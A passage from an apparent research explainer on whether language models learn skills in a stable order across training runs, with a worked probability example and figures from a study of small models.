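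Their dates may exaggerate how much the timing of a skill as a whole varies between runs. Different prompts for the same skill became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would probably vary less. They also tested only elementary skills and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### How the order can stay stable when the dates do not

As a hypothetical example, suppose models learn plurals after 5 billion tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2 billion, and two-digit addition after 20 billion, with a standard deviation of 6 billion. If these token counts are normally distributed and vary independently, models learn plurals first in about 99% of runs, even though they could easily learn addition anywhere between 10 and 30 billion tokens. Now suppose models learn subtraction after 22 billion tokens on average, with the same standard deviation as addition.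 They learn addition before subtraction in only about 59% of runs.

The broad order in which models learn skills can therefore be reliable, but not the exact time each skill appears or the order of skills learned close together. Some variation between runs doesn't change the order, because a run that is slow at everything learns the same skills in the same sequence.

Billa's small models learned tasks at anywhere from step 100 to step 56,000, depending on the task and model size. For hard tasks, the step typically differed by 300 to 3,600 between runs with different starting weights. The models learned easy tasks before hard ones in all three sets of runs. But Billa gives two figures for when the smallest model learned three-digit addition, 7,500 and 19,500 steps, presumably from different runs. The model learned the hardest modular arithmetic task between those two points, at 16,000 steps.

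The average order in which earlier models learned skills is therefore the best guide to which skill comes next, as long as the skills are far apart in that order. An early checkpoint could improve this prediction by showing that a particular run is ahead or behind, but none of these studies tests this for a broad set of skills.
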